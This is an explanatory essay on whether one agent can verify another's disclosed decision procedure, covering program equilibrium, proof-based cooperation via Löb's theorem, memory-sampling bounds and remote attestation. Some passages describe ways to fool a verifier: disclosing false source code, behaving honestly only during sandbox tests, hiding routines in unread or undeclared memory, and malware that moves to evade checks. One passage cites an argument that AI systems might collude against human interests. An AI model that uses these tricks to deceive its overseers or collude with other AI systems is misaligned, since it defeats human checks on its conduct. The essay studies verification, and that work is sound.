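# Can one agent verify that another has disclosed its whole decision procedure?

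## The question and the three claims inside it

An agent's decision procedure is everything that determines what the agent does in each situation, including routines that rarely run. One agent, the discloser, shows its decision procedure to another, the verifier, which has to judge whether it can rely on what it has seen. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and computability theory and cryptography supply most of the tools for checking. The agents are usually computer programs, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) treats a company reading another company's bylaws as a similar case.

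In episode 49 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines running a charity whose donations an AI system manages, and telling an outsider, "Look, this is the source code that I'm using". Suppose the outsider is a second charity. Both charities want wells in the same district, and each would rather the other paid for them. The first charity sends a folder containing a short program and a covering note. In the note, it explains that the program pays half the cost if the second charity pays the other half, and otherwise pays nothing.

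Before the second charity sends its money, it has to believe three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true. The identity claim is that the program named in the note is the one that will act. The completeness claim is that nothing undisclosed also acts or can take over. The behaviour claim is that the program acts as described in the note.

Suppose the folder holds two programs, one from March and one from June, and the note identifies the March program as the one in force. The server runs the June program, which never pays anybody. The first charity has concealed nothing, since both programs are in the folder. The March program would also behave as described. Only the identity claim is false, but that is enough for the second charity to lose its money.

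Now suppose the server runs the March program, as promised. The program orders the payment correctly, but a script outside the folder runs every night and cancels any large transfer before the bank executes it. The completeness claim fails, and the other two hold. The script is a hidden routine, a part of the decision procedure that the verifier has not seen, or has seen but not recognised. An employee with authority to stop payments could serve as a hidden routine too.

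Finally, suppose the script is deleted, so the March program runs alone. One line lets it pay only if the second charity's money arrived before the first of March. The folder went out after that date, so the program will never pay. The second charity had the full code and still believed something false, this time about what the program would do.

Something like the last case happened in an early tournament, around 2014, that Oesterheld described on AXRP. Many entrants wrote programs that searched the opponent's text for a particular word as a sign of good intentions. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the expected words and defected anyway.

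Reading more carefully helps, up to a point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 published strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled. Newer models may well do better. However, the strategies came from a research library, whose contributors had no reason to mislead a reader. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some agents to deceive opponents through the presentation or logic of their code, and those agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

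Time complicates the identity claim. *How could AIs see each other's source code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the question of how a running system could prove what code it is running now from the question of how it could prove what code it will run later. One reply treats the first as an ordinary empirical question, which an observer might settle by attaching a debugger to the processor and copying out the memory. That is a reasonable answer to the first question, but a copy of the memory doesn't show what code the machine will run later.

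### What a credible disclosure is worth

The usual model for situations like that of the two charities is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, which are the traditional ones, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
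| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player more whatever the other player does. It yields 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two players who can learn nothing about each other therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Disclosure can recover the missing 2 points, but only if the disclosed procedure gives the verifier a reason to cooperate. If the procedure always cooperates, the verifier does best to defect and collect 5. If it cooperates exactly when the verifier does, the verifier gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates out of self-interest.

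But a discloser can do even better with a false disclosure. If the verifier believes it and cooperates, the discloser can defect and get 5, leaving the verifier with 0. Suppose the verifier thinks the disclosure is genuine with probability *p*, and that otherwise the discloser will defect regardless. Cooperating then yields 3*p* on average and defecting yields 1 either way, so the verifier should cooperate if *p* is above one third. That threshold is fairly low, but it is hard to find anything to base *p* on.

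### Programs that read each other

Game theory has a model in which *p* is simply 1. In a program game, also called an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's text as input before it outputs an action. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π₁‖π₂) for the action that program π₁ outputs after reading π₂. If *u*₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game, its payoff in the program game is

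$$U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=u_1\big(\mathrm{run}(\pi_1\|\pi_2),\ \mathrm{run}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)\big),$$

and likewise for player 2. The definition needs every program to halt on every input it might receive. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could raise its payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

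The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his running example, two programmers share a computer, and each must decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each is better off if both open their space than if neither does, but best off if only the other does, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. His solution is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

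Others had found the same program before him. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in the language of recursion theory, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote it in BASIC. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call it CliqueBot. A program can refer to its own text without circularity because a standard technique called quining lets it reconstruct that text in full from instructions it contains.

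Two copies of the program form an equilibrium. Both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other text, the opponent's comparison fails, so the opponent defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Mutual defection remains a stable outcome, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

An older argument for cooperation assumes that the players are alike. In Howard's account, which LaVictoire and colleagues quote, two perfectly rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students must get the same answer to an arithmetic problem, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will. This conclusion is only as well supported as the players' belief that they are alike. The copy-matching program checks for likeness by comparing the other program's text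 with its own, and it defects if they differ.

With the same device, credible disclosure can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation, including lopsided bargains. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can deliver any payoffs that the players could reach by some choice of strategies, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. In Oesterheld's example on AXRP, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first accepts this because the second would defect against any other program, leaving the first with at most 1.

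Copy-matching is too literal. An extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect, and so does a harmless rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Later work replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

For the verifier's problem, the model's assumptions matter more. Each program receives the text that the computer will run for the other player, so the identity claim holds by construction. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and Critch and colleagues state that their results need full visibility into the other side's "true operating procedures". The completeness claim also holds by construction, because the payoff formula depends only on the outputs of the two submitted programs. Behaviour is easy to determine because Tennenholtz's programs are loop-free texts in an agreed language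 whose meaning nobody disputes. The copy-matching program barely needs even that, since a player who understands its own program understands an exact copy.

Tennenholtz notes that the model could differ from reality because the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions they select. In the disk-space case, the shared computer may output "allow" for both programmers while one of them keeps the disk unplugged.

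Relaxing the identity assumption even a little can destroy the cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about which program the opponent submitted. If an honest program and a defecting lookalike produce the same belief, the program that receives it must respond to both in the same way. If it cooperates with the honest program, it also cooperates with the lookalike, whose owner gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3, so the honest pair is no longer an equilibrium. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when programs with higher payoffs spread through a population.

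### Proving that something exists, and that nothing else does

One example pair of programs is enough to show that mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium. Checking an example is usually far easier than finding one. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about mathematical proofs. A proof may be hard to find, but it is easy to check, and a program that checks proofs can fit into 350 lines of Python.

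The completeness claim, by contrast, is that no further routine exists, which examples alone cannot prove. The first charity may open a hundred directories and show that none contains anything that touches payments, but the cancelling script could be in the next one. The verifier can refute the claim by finding one such script, but finding none proves it only if the verifier knows it has seen every directory.

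The other two claims also contain denials. A single run in which a program pays shows that it sometimes pays, but showing that it never keeps money it promised requires ruling this out in every situation it could meet. If the identity claim extends into the future, it includes the claim that nobody will swap the program before it acts.

Claims of absence can be proved. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect while the program cooperates, which is a claim about infinitely many opponents. To prove it for the copy-matching program, note that the program defects against any opponent whose text differs from its own. It cooperates only with an exact copy, which also cooperates. The proof works because the set of possible opponents is known (every text that could arrive as input) and one property, whether the text matches, sorts all of them. The second charity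 has no such known set to check, because it does not know, for example, how many computers the first charity owns.

The work can be hard even with a boundary. In AXRP's *40* (2025), Jason Gross discusses proofs about neural networks, where the investigator can see every number in the network. Many of those numbers look like small noise that averages out to nothing. Gross says that proving they have no effect is quite challenging when the proof has to cover the worst case. Some projects he advises try to retrain networks to suppress the noise, so that there is less to prove harmless.

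Two regresses add to the difficulty. The first arises when agents predict each other. If each of two programs chooses its action by first running the other, each run starts another run and neither program ever decides. The second arises when the verifier uses a tool to examine a disclosure. The tool is itself a procedure, so someone can ask whether it is the tool it appears to be, whether anything else acts alongside it, and whether it does what its maker says.

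## Two programs that show each other their source code

The most direct way for a program to use its opponent's source code is to run it. Suppose program A runs program B with A's source code as input, then copies the action B outputs. A cooperates if B always cooperates and defects if B always defects. If only one player uses a program like A, the other player has a good reason to cooperate, since A will copy whatever B does.

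If both players submit a program that predicts the other's move by running the other's code, they set off the regress of mutual prediction. Player A's program runs player B's, which runs A's again, and so on without ever producing an answer. If the rules count a program that never halts as a defector, both players get a payoff of 1, the same as if they had disclosed nothing.

### Stopping at random

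In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) removes the loop by adding one line. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without examining the opponent's program. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result, as before.

If ε = 0.05, A's program makes a random draw that gives it a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which makes its own draw with the same 5% chance and otherwise simulates A's program, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after *n* draws is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after 10 draws, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. On average the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 19.

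When a draw comes up at some level, that level cooperates. Each level above copies the one below it, so A's program cooperates too. Every chain that stops ends this way, and the chance that a chain never stops is zero, so two such programs cooperate with probability 1. The 5% affects only how long they take.

Could B gain by submitting something else? Let *q* be the probability that B's program cooperates when it reads A's. The simulated copy of B's program cooperates with the same probability, so A's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*. With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), B's average payoff is

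$$u_B(q) = 1.2 + 2.75q - 0.95q^2,$$

which rises all the way from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1. A program that always defects earns B 1.2, and one that always cooperates earns 3. B would love a program that cooperates in the simulation and defects for real, but B's program receives the same input both times and has no way to tell which run counts.

Against a constant defector, A gets 0.95 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. A smaller ε shrinks that loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 99 at ε = 0.01. With these payoffs, once ε exceeds one third, B does better by defecting some of the time, and the pair is no longer an equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the limit as two thirds, but for payoffs in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets only 4.

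In the AXRP episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the host, Filan, objects that all this back-and-forth looks wasteful. Oesterheld mostly agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could detect what the two programs are about to do and pick the depth of the chain at random without making the calls.

The design borrows from tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes the randomly stopping program as simulating such a repeated game. The 5% draw puts the program in the first round, where it has no earlier move to respond to. In his original paper, Oesterheld turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way and proves that the programs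 inherit properties of the strategies. The method covers only strategies that depend on nothing but the opponent's last move, which he concedes is very restrictive.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also reason about its opponent's code without running it. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Oesterheld traces the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev. LaVictoire and colleagues studied an idealised version called FairBot.

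Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided their proof searches are allowed to go on long enough. Their design seems to bring back the regress, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has a line of code that lets it go first. Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% of them predicted that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

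In a variant that is easier to understand, the program looks for a proof of the weaker claim that if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates. Against an exact copy, both halves of that claim describe the same computation, so the proof is trivial. The variant also still works when the copy has extra spaces or rewording that doesn't change what the program does, whereas the copy-matching program fails.

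DUPOC needs the stronger claim that the opponent cooperates, with no "if". That takes a result from logic called Löb's theorem. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about what programs output. Write ⊢ *P* for "arithmetic proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, made inside arithmetic, that *P* has a proof. The theorem is:

$$\text{If } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

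Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If arithmetic could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. A consistent system can therefore prove □*P* → *P* (if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true) only for statements it can already prove, so it can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

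For two copies of DUPOC, though, there is another way to get □*P* → *P*. Let *C* be the statement that the copies cooperate with each other. If *C* has a proof, both searches find it and both programs cooperate, which makes *C* true. So □*C* → *C* follows from the source code, without assuming in general that provable statements are true. *C* then follows by Löb's theorem.

The proof of the theorem shows where the circle closes:

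1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then *C*". A standard technique for self-reference, similar to quining, makes this possible.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then so does "if Ψ has a proof, then *C*", because the two are equivalent. Arithmetic can also confirm that a given proof is a proof, so "Ψ has a proof" has a proof too. Put together, these give a proof of *C*.
3. From the source code, if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true. Combined with step 2, this means that if Ψ has a proof, then *C*.
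4. But that conclusion is Ψ. The argument has just proved Ψ, so Ψ has a proof, and therefore *C* is true.

Neither program has to go first, because the proof is about both programs at once and doesn't involve running either. Critch and colleagues also consider the mirror image of DUPOC, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though it sounds friendlier. Oesterheld explains on AXRP that "cooperate" and "defect" are just labels as far as the logic is concerned. The programs end up taking whichever action they try to prove.

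#### Proofs of limited length

As described so far, DUPOC isn't quite a program. If there is no proof to find, an unlimited search never ends, and the program never gets as far as defecting. Critch therefore limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters, which calls for a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₘ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *m* characters", and let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, if

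$$\vdash \forall k > k_1:\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p[k] \rightarrow p[k],$$

and *f*(*k*) grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, then there is a threshold *k*₂ such that

$$\vdash \forall k > k_2:\ p[k].$$

For two copies of DUPOC, *p*[*k*] is the statement that they cooperate when the limit is *k*, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The logarithm appears because a proof about *k* has to write *k* down, which takes roughly log *k* symbols. The necessary proof therefore grows much more slowly than the search limit, and fits within it once *k* is large enough.

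If the limit on proof length is too small, both programs defect. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are not enough even to prove that a program that always defects will defect, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty in any reasonable proof language.

Searching through all those strings in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the result doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs try the known proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. In 2022, Critch and colleagues expected that a working version could be built on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, but they still listed this as an open problem.

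#### Opponents of other kinds

The copy-matching program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, while two DUPOC programs can cooperate even if one is written in Python and the other in C++, and even if their limits on proof length differ. Critch proves mutual cooperation for a broad class of programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the opponent will.

DUPOC cooperates even with Oesterheld's randomly stopping program, as Oesterheld showed in a 2022 note. The randomly stopping program's code implies that it cooperates if DUPOC does. DUPOC's code implies that DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that the randomly stopping program cooperates. Together, these imply □*P* → *P*, where *P* is the statement that the randomly stopping program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, *P* is then provable, so DUPOC cooperates.

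Both designs also cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so they get 3 where defecting would get them 5. PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues introduced, also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector. The randomly stopping program fails a strict version of this requirement because, at ε = 0.05, it cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. Oesterheld relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is 0.95 or lower, and PrudentBot defects if it is higher.

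It is less clear how much of this carries over to agents that can't produce complete proofs about one another. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but wonders what programs anyone can really prove things about. Filan reads the theory as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Critch and colleagues offer some support for this with a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. The probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* = 0.95. But this version still relies on exact proofs, since the uncertainty is about what the program will do.

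### The program shown and the program run

These methods settle the behaviour claim for the code as given. A simulation samples what the code does against this particular opponent, and a proof establishes what it will do. Critch and colleagues show that DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and that proof is correct if the proof system is sound.

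Nisan Stiennon describes a way to beat DUPOC in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an informal post arguing that AI systems might use proofs and cryptography to cooperate with each other, possibly against human interests. Stiennon imagines being an AI that writes DUPOC, shows it to another agent and says "this is my source code". The other agent checks the code and cooperates, but Stiennon's AI defects.

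Suppose the victim runs DUPOC too. It reads the text, finds a valid proof that the program it was shown cooperates, and cooperates. It gets 0 and the cheat gets 5. A victim that runs the randomly stopping program does no better, because it simulates the text it received, and that text cooperates. An openly declared defector would have earned only 1.2 on average against the same victim.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because DUPOC wasn't reading the defector's actual code when it cooperated. In the Python code that Critch and colleagues use, every program has an attribute that holds its source text, and the function that plays the game passes this text to the opponent. They stipulate that the attribute holds a valid copy. Stiennon's cheat puts a different text there, and DUPOC reads that instead.

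A verifier can't prove from the disclosed source code alone that the discloser runs it. Suppose two agents disclose the same program, but only one of them runs it. The verifier's proof checker receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, however powerful the proof system is and however long the search runs. Adding a line to the program that declares it to be the one in use doesn't help, because an agent that runs something else can disclose that line too.

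The cryptographic tools in *Proof of Collusion* have the same limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets a discloser convince the verifier that a program has some property without revealing the program. That is useful if the code is secret, but the proof is still about a program the discloser possesses. In Stiennon's notation, agent A1 can prove whatever it likes about agent A2, but unless it also proves that A1 and A2 are the same agent, it can then ignore A2 and act however it chooses.

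Human institutions' written policies can also differ from what their staff do, so they use inspectors to check. Critch and colleagues sketch an affidavit for two institutions that each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. It contains a prediction that both will cooperate, which comes true because both read it. Löb's theorem permits this kind of circular argument. But the argument works only once somebody has established that the staff follow the written policies, so the affidavit comes with records from representatives who have examined the other side's policies, culture and personnel.

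Stiennon does think an agent could prove that A1 and A2 are the same, and lists some tools for doing so. All of them involve hardware, and each depends on an assumption of its own:

| Proposed repair | What it could establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave (a sealed part of a processor that can sign a report of the code inside it) | This code is running in the enclave | The manufacturer built the chip as described, and nobody has extracted the signing key |
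| Secure boot (each piece of software checks the next one's signature before starting it) | The machine started with approved software | The first piece is honest, the signing keys are safe, and nobody altered the software after startup |
| Audits of chip factories | The factory makes the chips it claims to make | The auditors saw the production of this chip, and nobody swapped it afterwards |
| Probabilistically checkable proofs about chip designs (proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few random bits) | The design has the required property | The chip follows the design |

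The last row has the same structure as the original problem, with a chip in place of a program. A proof about the design doesn't show that the chip follows it, so somebody still has to inspect the chip. The tools work better together than separately. A factory audit, for example, supports the assumption that the chip follows its design. This is presumably why Stiennon proposes combining them.

### Running code as an empirical fact

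The contributor to the LessWrong discussion who treated the identity claim as an ordinary empirical question seems right that an agent can still learn which code is running by observation, as it learns any other fact. Once the verifier knows that the disclosed code is the code that will act, a proof can show that the discloser will cooperate. But the verifier has to look at the machine to know which code will act.

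Suppose a verifier must be more than one third sure that the code is genuine before it cooperates, and it starts out 20% sure. A flawless proof about the text leaves its confidence at 20%, because a cheat can supply the same text and proof. If the verifier instead inspects the machine, and a genuine discloser passes the inspection 95% of the time and a cheat 20% of the time, a pass raises its confidence to 54%, which is enough. The inspection helps even though it is far less rigorous than the proof, because a cheat is less likely to pass it.

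Another contributor suggests a less decisive test, which is to run the disclosed code in a sandbox, predict how the discloser will respond to various messages, and compare the predictions with its actual responses. A mismatch would expose a substitution, but a match is weaker evidence because, as someone else in the discussion notes, a deceptive system can simulate an honest one. It could run DUPOC for every test message and something else when the payoffs are real.

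The contributor who called running code an empirical fact compares inspection to airport security. A traveller can get through by hiding contraband cleverly or by not carrying any, and the checkpoint works if it makes hiding contraband harder than it is worth, which doesn't require its designers to be smarter than every smuggler. A critic replied that airport security deals with familiar risks and known ways of hiding things, whereas an agent inspecting an unfamiliar and possibly cleverer one can't list the tricks it should look for. That makes the 20% in the example above hard to estimate. If cheats actually pass the inspection half the time, a pass leaves the verifier only 32% confident, so it should defect.

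## A memory with one address left unread

Suppose the first charity runs one machine with one memory of *N* addresses. The second charity can query any address, which means asking what it contains, and it always gets the true answer. It would also recognise any part of a hidden routine on sight. It has found none in the addresses it has read so far, and it would like to stop before reading them all.

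A verifier can't be certain that an agent hides nothing if it leaves even one memory address unread. Suppose a verifier that follows a fixed procedure examines an agent that hides nothing, and halts with the verdict "nothing hidden" without having read address *a*. A second agent could have the same memory except at *a*, where it holds one instruction of a hidden routine. The verifier's first query is the same for both agents because it has learned nothing yet, and the answer is the same because the query isn't about *a*. Each later query depends only on the procedure and the answers so far, so the queries and answers remain the same until the verifier halts. It therefore gives both agents the same verdict, which is right for the first and wrong for the second. A verdict of "something hidden" would have been wrong for the first.

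This is a diagonal argument, which uses a procedure's own behaviour to build a case that the procedure gets wrong. It holds even if the verifier has unlimited computing power between queries and chooses each address based on earlier answers. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, present the same idea as a game against an opponent who decides the memory's contents as the verifier reads them. The opponent answers "empty" to the first *N* − 1 queries, and the verdict still depends on the last address. With 2²⁰ addresses, the verifier needs 1,048,576 reads to be certain.

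The argument also applies to a program that the verifier can only test from outside. Each address then stands for an input, and its content for the program's output on that input. If the second charity leaves any message untried, some other program gives the same replies to its tests and defects on that message. When messages can be any length, no finite number of tests is enough. The proofs about DUPOC avoid this problem because they start from the program's text, which specifies what the program does on every input.

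### One memory against every fast verifier

The second agent above defeats only the verifier it was designed for. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, built a single memory that defeats every fast verifier. They were working on the P versus NP problem, which asks, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the input's length *n*, such as *n*³ + 3.

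Their machines can consult an oracle, which is in effect a memory whose addresses are strings of bits. A machine writes down an address and learns whether it is occupied. The task is to decide, for a given *n*, whether any of the 2ⁿ addresses of length *n* is occupied. All the machines with a polynomial time limit fit into one infinite list, and machine *i* takes at most *pᵢ*(*n*) steps. The memory starts out empty, and stage *i* of the construction deals with machine *i*:

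1. Choose a length *n* beyond all the lengths that earlier stages used, and large enough that *pᵢ*(*n*) is less than 2ⁿ.
2. Run machine *i* on length *n* with the memory as it stands. It doesn't have time to query all the addresses of that length.
3. If it answers that some address is occupied, add nothing. If it answers that none is, fill the first address of length *n* that it didn't query.
4. From now on, add only strings longer than 2ⁿ. Machine *i* had no time to write out a query that long, so later stages can't change any answer it received. Go on to machine *i* + 1.

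If we ignore the earlier stages, a machine limited to *n*³ + 3 steps has 732 steps for 512 addresses at length 9, so it might read them all. At length 10 it has 1,003 steps for 1,024 addresses, so it leaves at least 21 unread, and the argument requires only one.

Step 3 makes machine *i* wrong about length *n*, and step 4 keeps it wrong on the finished memory. Every machine on the list therefore fails on at least one length, although the memory is almost empty. For any *n*, at most one address with length at least *n* and less than 2ⁿ is occupied. Baker and colleagues add that a small change to the proof gives a memory on which every correct machine needs exponential time for all but finitely many inputs.

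The machines would still fail with a somewhat larger time limit. A variant in *Complexity and Ramsey Largeness of Sets of Oracles Separating Complexity Classes* (2022) allows *n* to the power log *n* steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. For 64-bit addresses, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 69 billion queries, or one for every 268 million addresses.

The form of access matters. Baker and colleagues point out that their proof fails if the machine gets a tape that lists all the occupied addresses in order. Because their memory is nearly empty, a machine could read down the list until the entries became longer than *n*, and it would then know the answer. The first charity could hand over such a list, but the second would have to believe that it is complete.

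### Proofs of presence and absence

So far the discloser has only answered questions. It could also help by pointing the verifier to a set of entries that settles the matter. Arora and Barak call such a set a certificate. A certificate that some address is occupied needs only the entry for one occupied address, but a certificate that no address is occupied needs all *N* entries, because any entry left out could be the occupied one.

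Baker and colleagues prove a version of this for machines that can guess. Such a machine accepts if at least one possible guess leads it to accept, so the guess can stand for a hint from the discloser. Suppose a machine is supposed to accept exactly when no address of length *n* is occupied. They first run it with all of those addresses empty. If no hint makes it accept, they leave the addresses empty, and the machine has failed to confirm a true claim. If some hint does, they fill one of the addresses that the machine did not read on that run. The same hint still makes it accept, because every address it reads is still empty, but the claim is now false.

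Some kinds of absence take fewer checks to prove. Suppose the first charity has 20 computers, and a cable may or may not connect any two of them, which makes 190 possible cables. To prove that the computers form a single network, the charity needs to show only 19 cables that link them all. To prove that they form two separate networks of ten, it has to show that all 100 possible cables between the two groups are missing. If the verifier is told the groups, it can skip the other 90. Without that hint, it may have to check all 190, as Arora and Barak show. A hint about an empty memory doesn't reduce the number of checks, because each address could change the answer by itself.

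### What random reads can find

A verifier that can live with some doubt can read a random sample. If *x* of the *N* addresses hold hidden content and the verifier reads *c* different addresses at random, it finds at least one of the *x* with probability

$$P = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{c-1}\frac{N-x-j}{N-j}.$$

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, use this formula to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. For a memory with 2²⁰ addresses, it gives:

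| Hidden addresses | Addresses read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10,486 (1% of the memory) | 460 | 99% |
| 1 | 1,038,091 | 99% |

When a large amount of content is hidden, the number of random reads needed to detect it depends far more on the fraction of the memory it fills than on the memory's size. In an example from Ateniese and colleagues, reading 460 random blocks out of 10,000 detects the loss of 1% of a file with a probability above 99%, and about the same number of reads would detect a 1% loss in a file a thousand times as long. If only one address is hidden, the chance of detection equals the share of the memory that the verifier reads.

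Suppose the second charity initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden routine, and 10,000 random reads find no sign of one. That probability should fall below 0.01% if the routine would fill 1,000 addresses, but only to 49.8% if it would fit into one.

The minimum size of a harmful routine therefore matters in practice. Ateniese and colleagues distinguish a storage company that deletes files to resell the space, and has to delete a lot to make money, from one that wants to hide a small accident. Sampling deters the first company but does little about the second, even though changing one bit can make an encrypted file useless. A script that cancels payments is also short, and a single altered instruction elsewhere might be enough to start it.

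Reading addresses in a random order doesn't reduce the number of reads needed to be certain that a memory is clean, because the verifier can't be sure until it has read every address. A random order can save reads on other questions. To find the majority value among three bits, a fixed order needs three reads in the worst case, but a random order needs at most 8/3 on average, because the verifier can stop when the first two bits agree.

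### What the odds take for granted

The formula contains *N*, so the verifier has to know how large the memory is. If the first charity declares 2²⁰ addresses but has twice as many, it can put the script in the undeclared half. The verifier then has no chance of finding it by reading the declared half, whether it makes 10,000 reads or a million.

The discloser must also not be able to predict the queries. If the verifier's procedure is fixed and the discloser has a copy, the discloser can run it in advance, find the addresses it skips and hide the script there, much as Baker and colleagues do at each stage. Random queries prevent this only if the verifier keeps them secret until the discloser has committed itself. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), a proposal for checking a device's memory with software alone, derives the order of the reads from a random seed. Without the seed, an attacker can guess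 the next of *d* addresses with probability at most 1/(*d* − *i*) after *i* reads. For 2²⁰ addresses, this bound starts at about one in a million and stays small until few addresses are left.

An unforeseeable query is little use if the answer doesn't come from the memory in question. If a region contains only zeros, a device can answer "zero" without reading it and use the region for something else. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* recommends filling unused memory with random values to prevent this. A device could also keep a clean copy of everything and answer from the copy. Ateniese and colleagues' protocol would not detect this. It is meant to let a storage company prove that it has the customer's file, whatever else it has, but the second charity wants to know that there is nothing else.

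#### Content that moves

The odds also hold only if the hidden content stays where it is. Researchers have studied what happens when it moves during remote attestation, in which a device gives a distant verifier evidence of what its memory contains. The verifier typically sends a fresh random number, and the device computes a fingerprint from that number, its memory and a secret key. The verifier then compares the result with the one it expects. Malware can try to escape detection by copying itself from memory the device hasn't read yet into memory it has already read.

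The simplest defence is to let nothing else run until the device has read its whole memory, but that is a problem for a device that must also control a motor or a heart monitor. SMARM instead divides the memory into blocks and reads them in a secret random order, so other programs can run between blocks. In *SMARM+*, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) adapted this method to common microcontrollers. They found that using small blocks barely disturbed the device's other tasks, but storing the secret order then took more protected memory.

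Suppose the malware fits into one of *n* blocks and can tell how many blocks the device has read, but not which ones. Its best strategy is to jump to a random block after each read. The next block the device reads is the one with the malware in it with probability 1/*n*, so the malware survives a full pass with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

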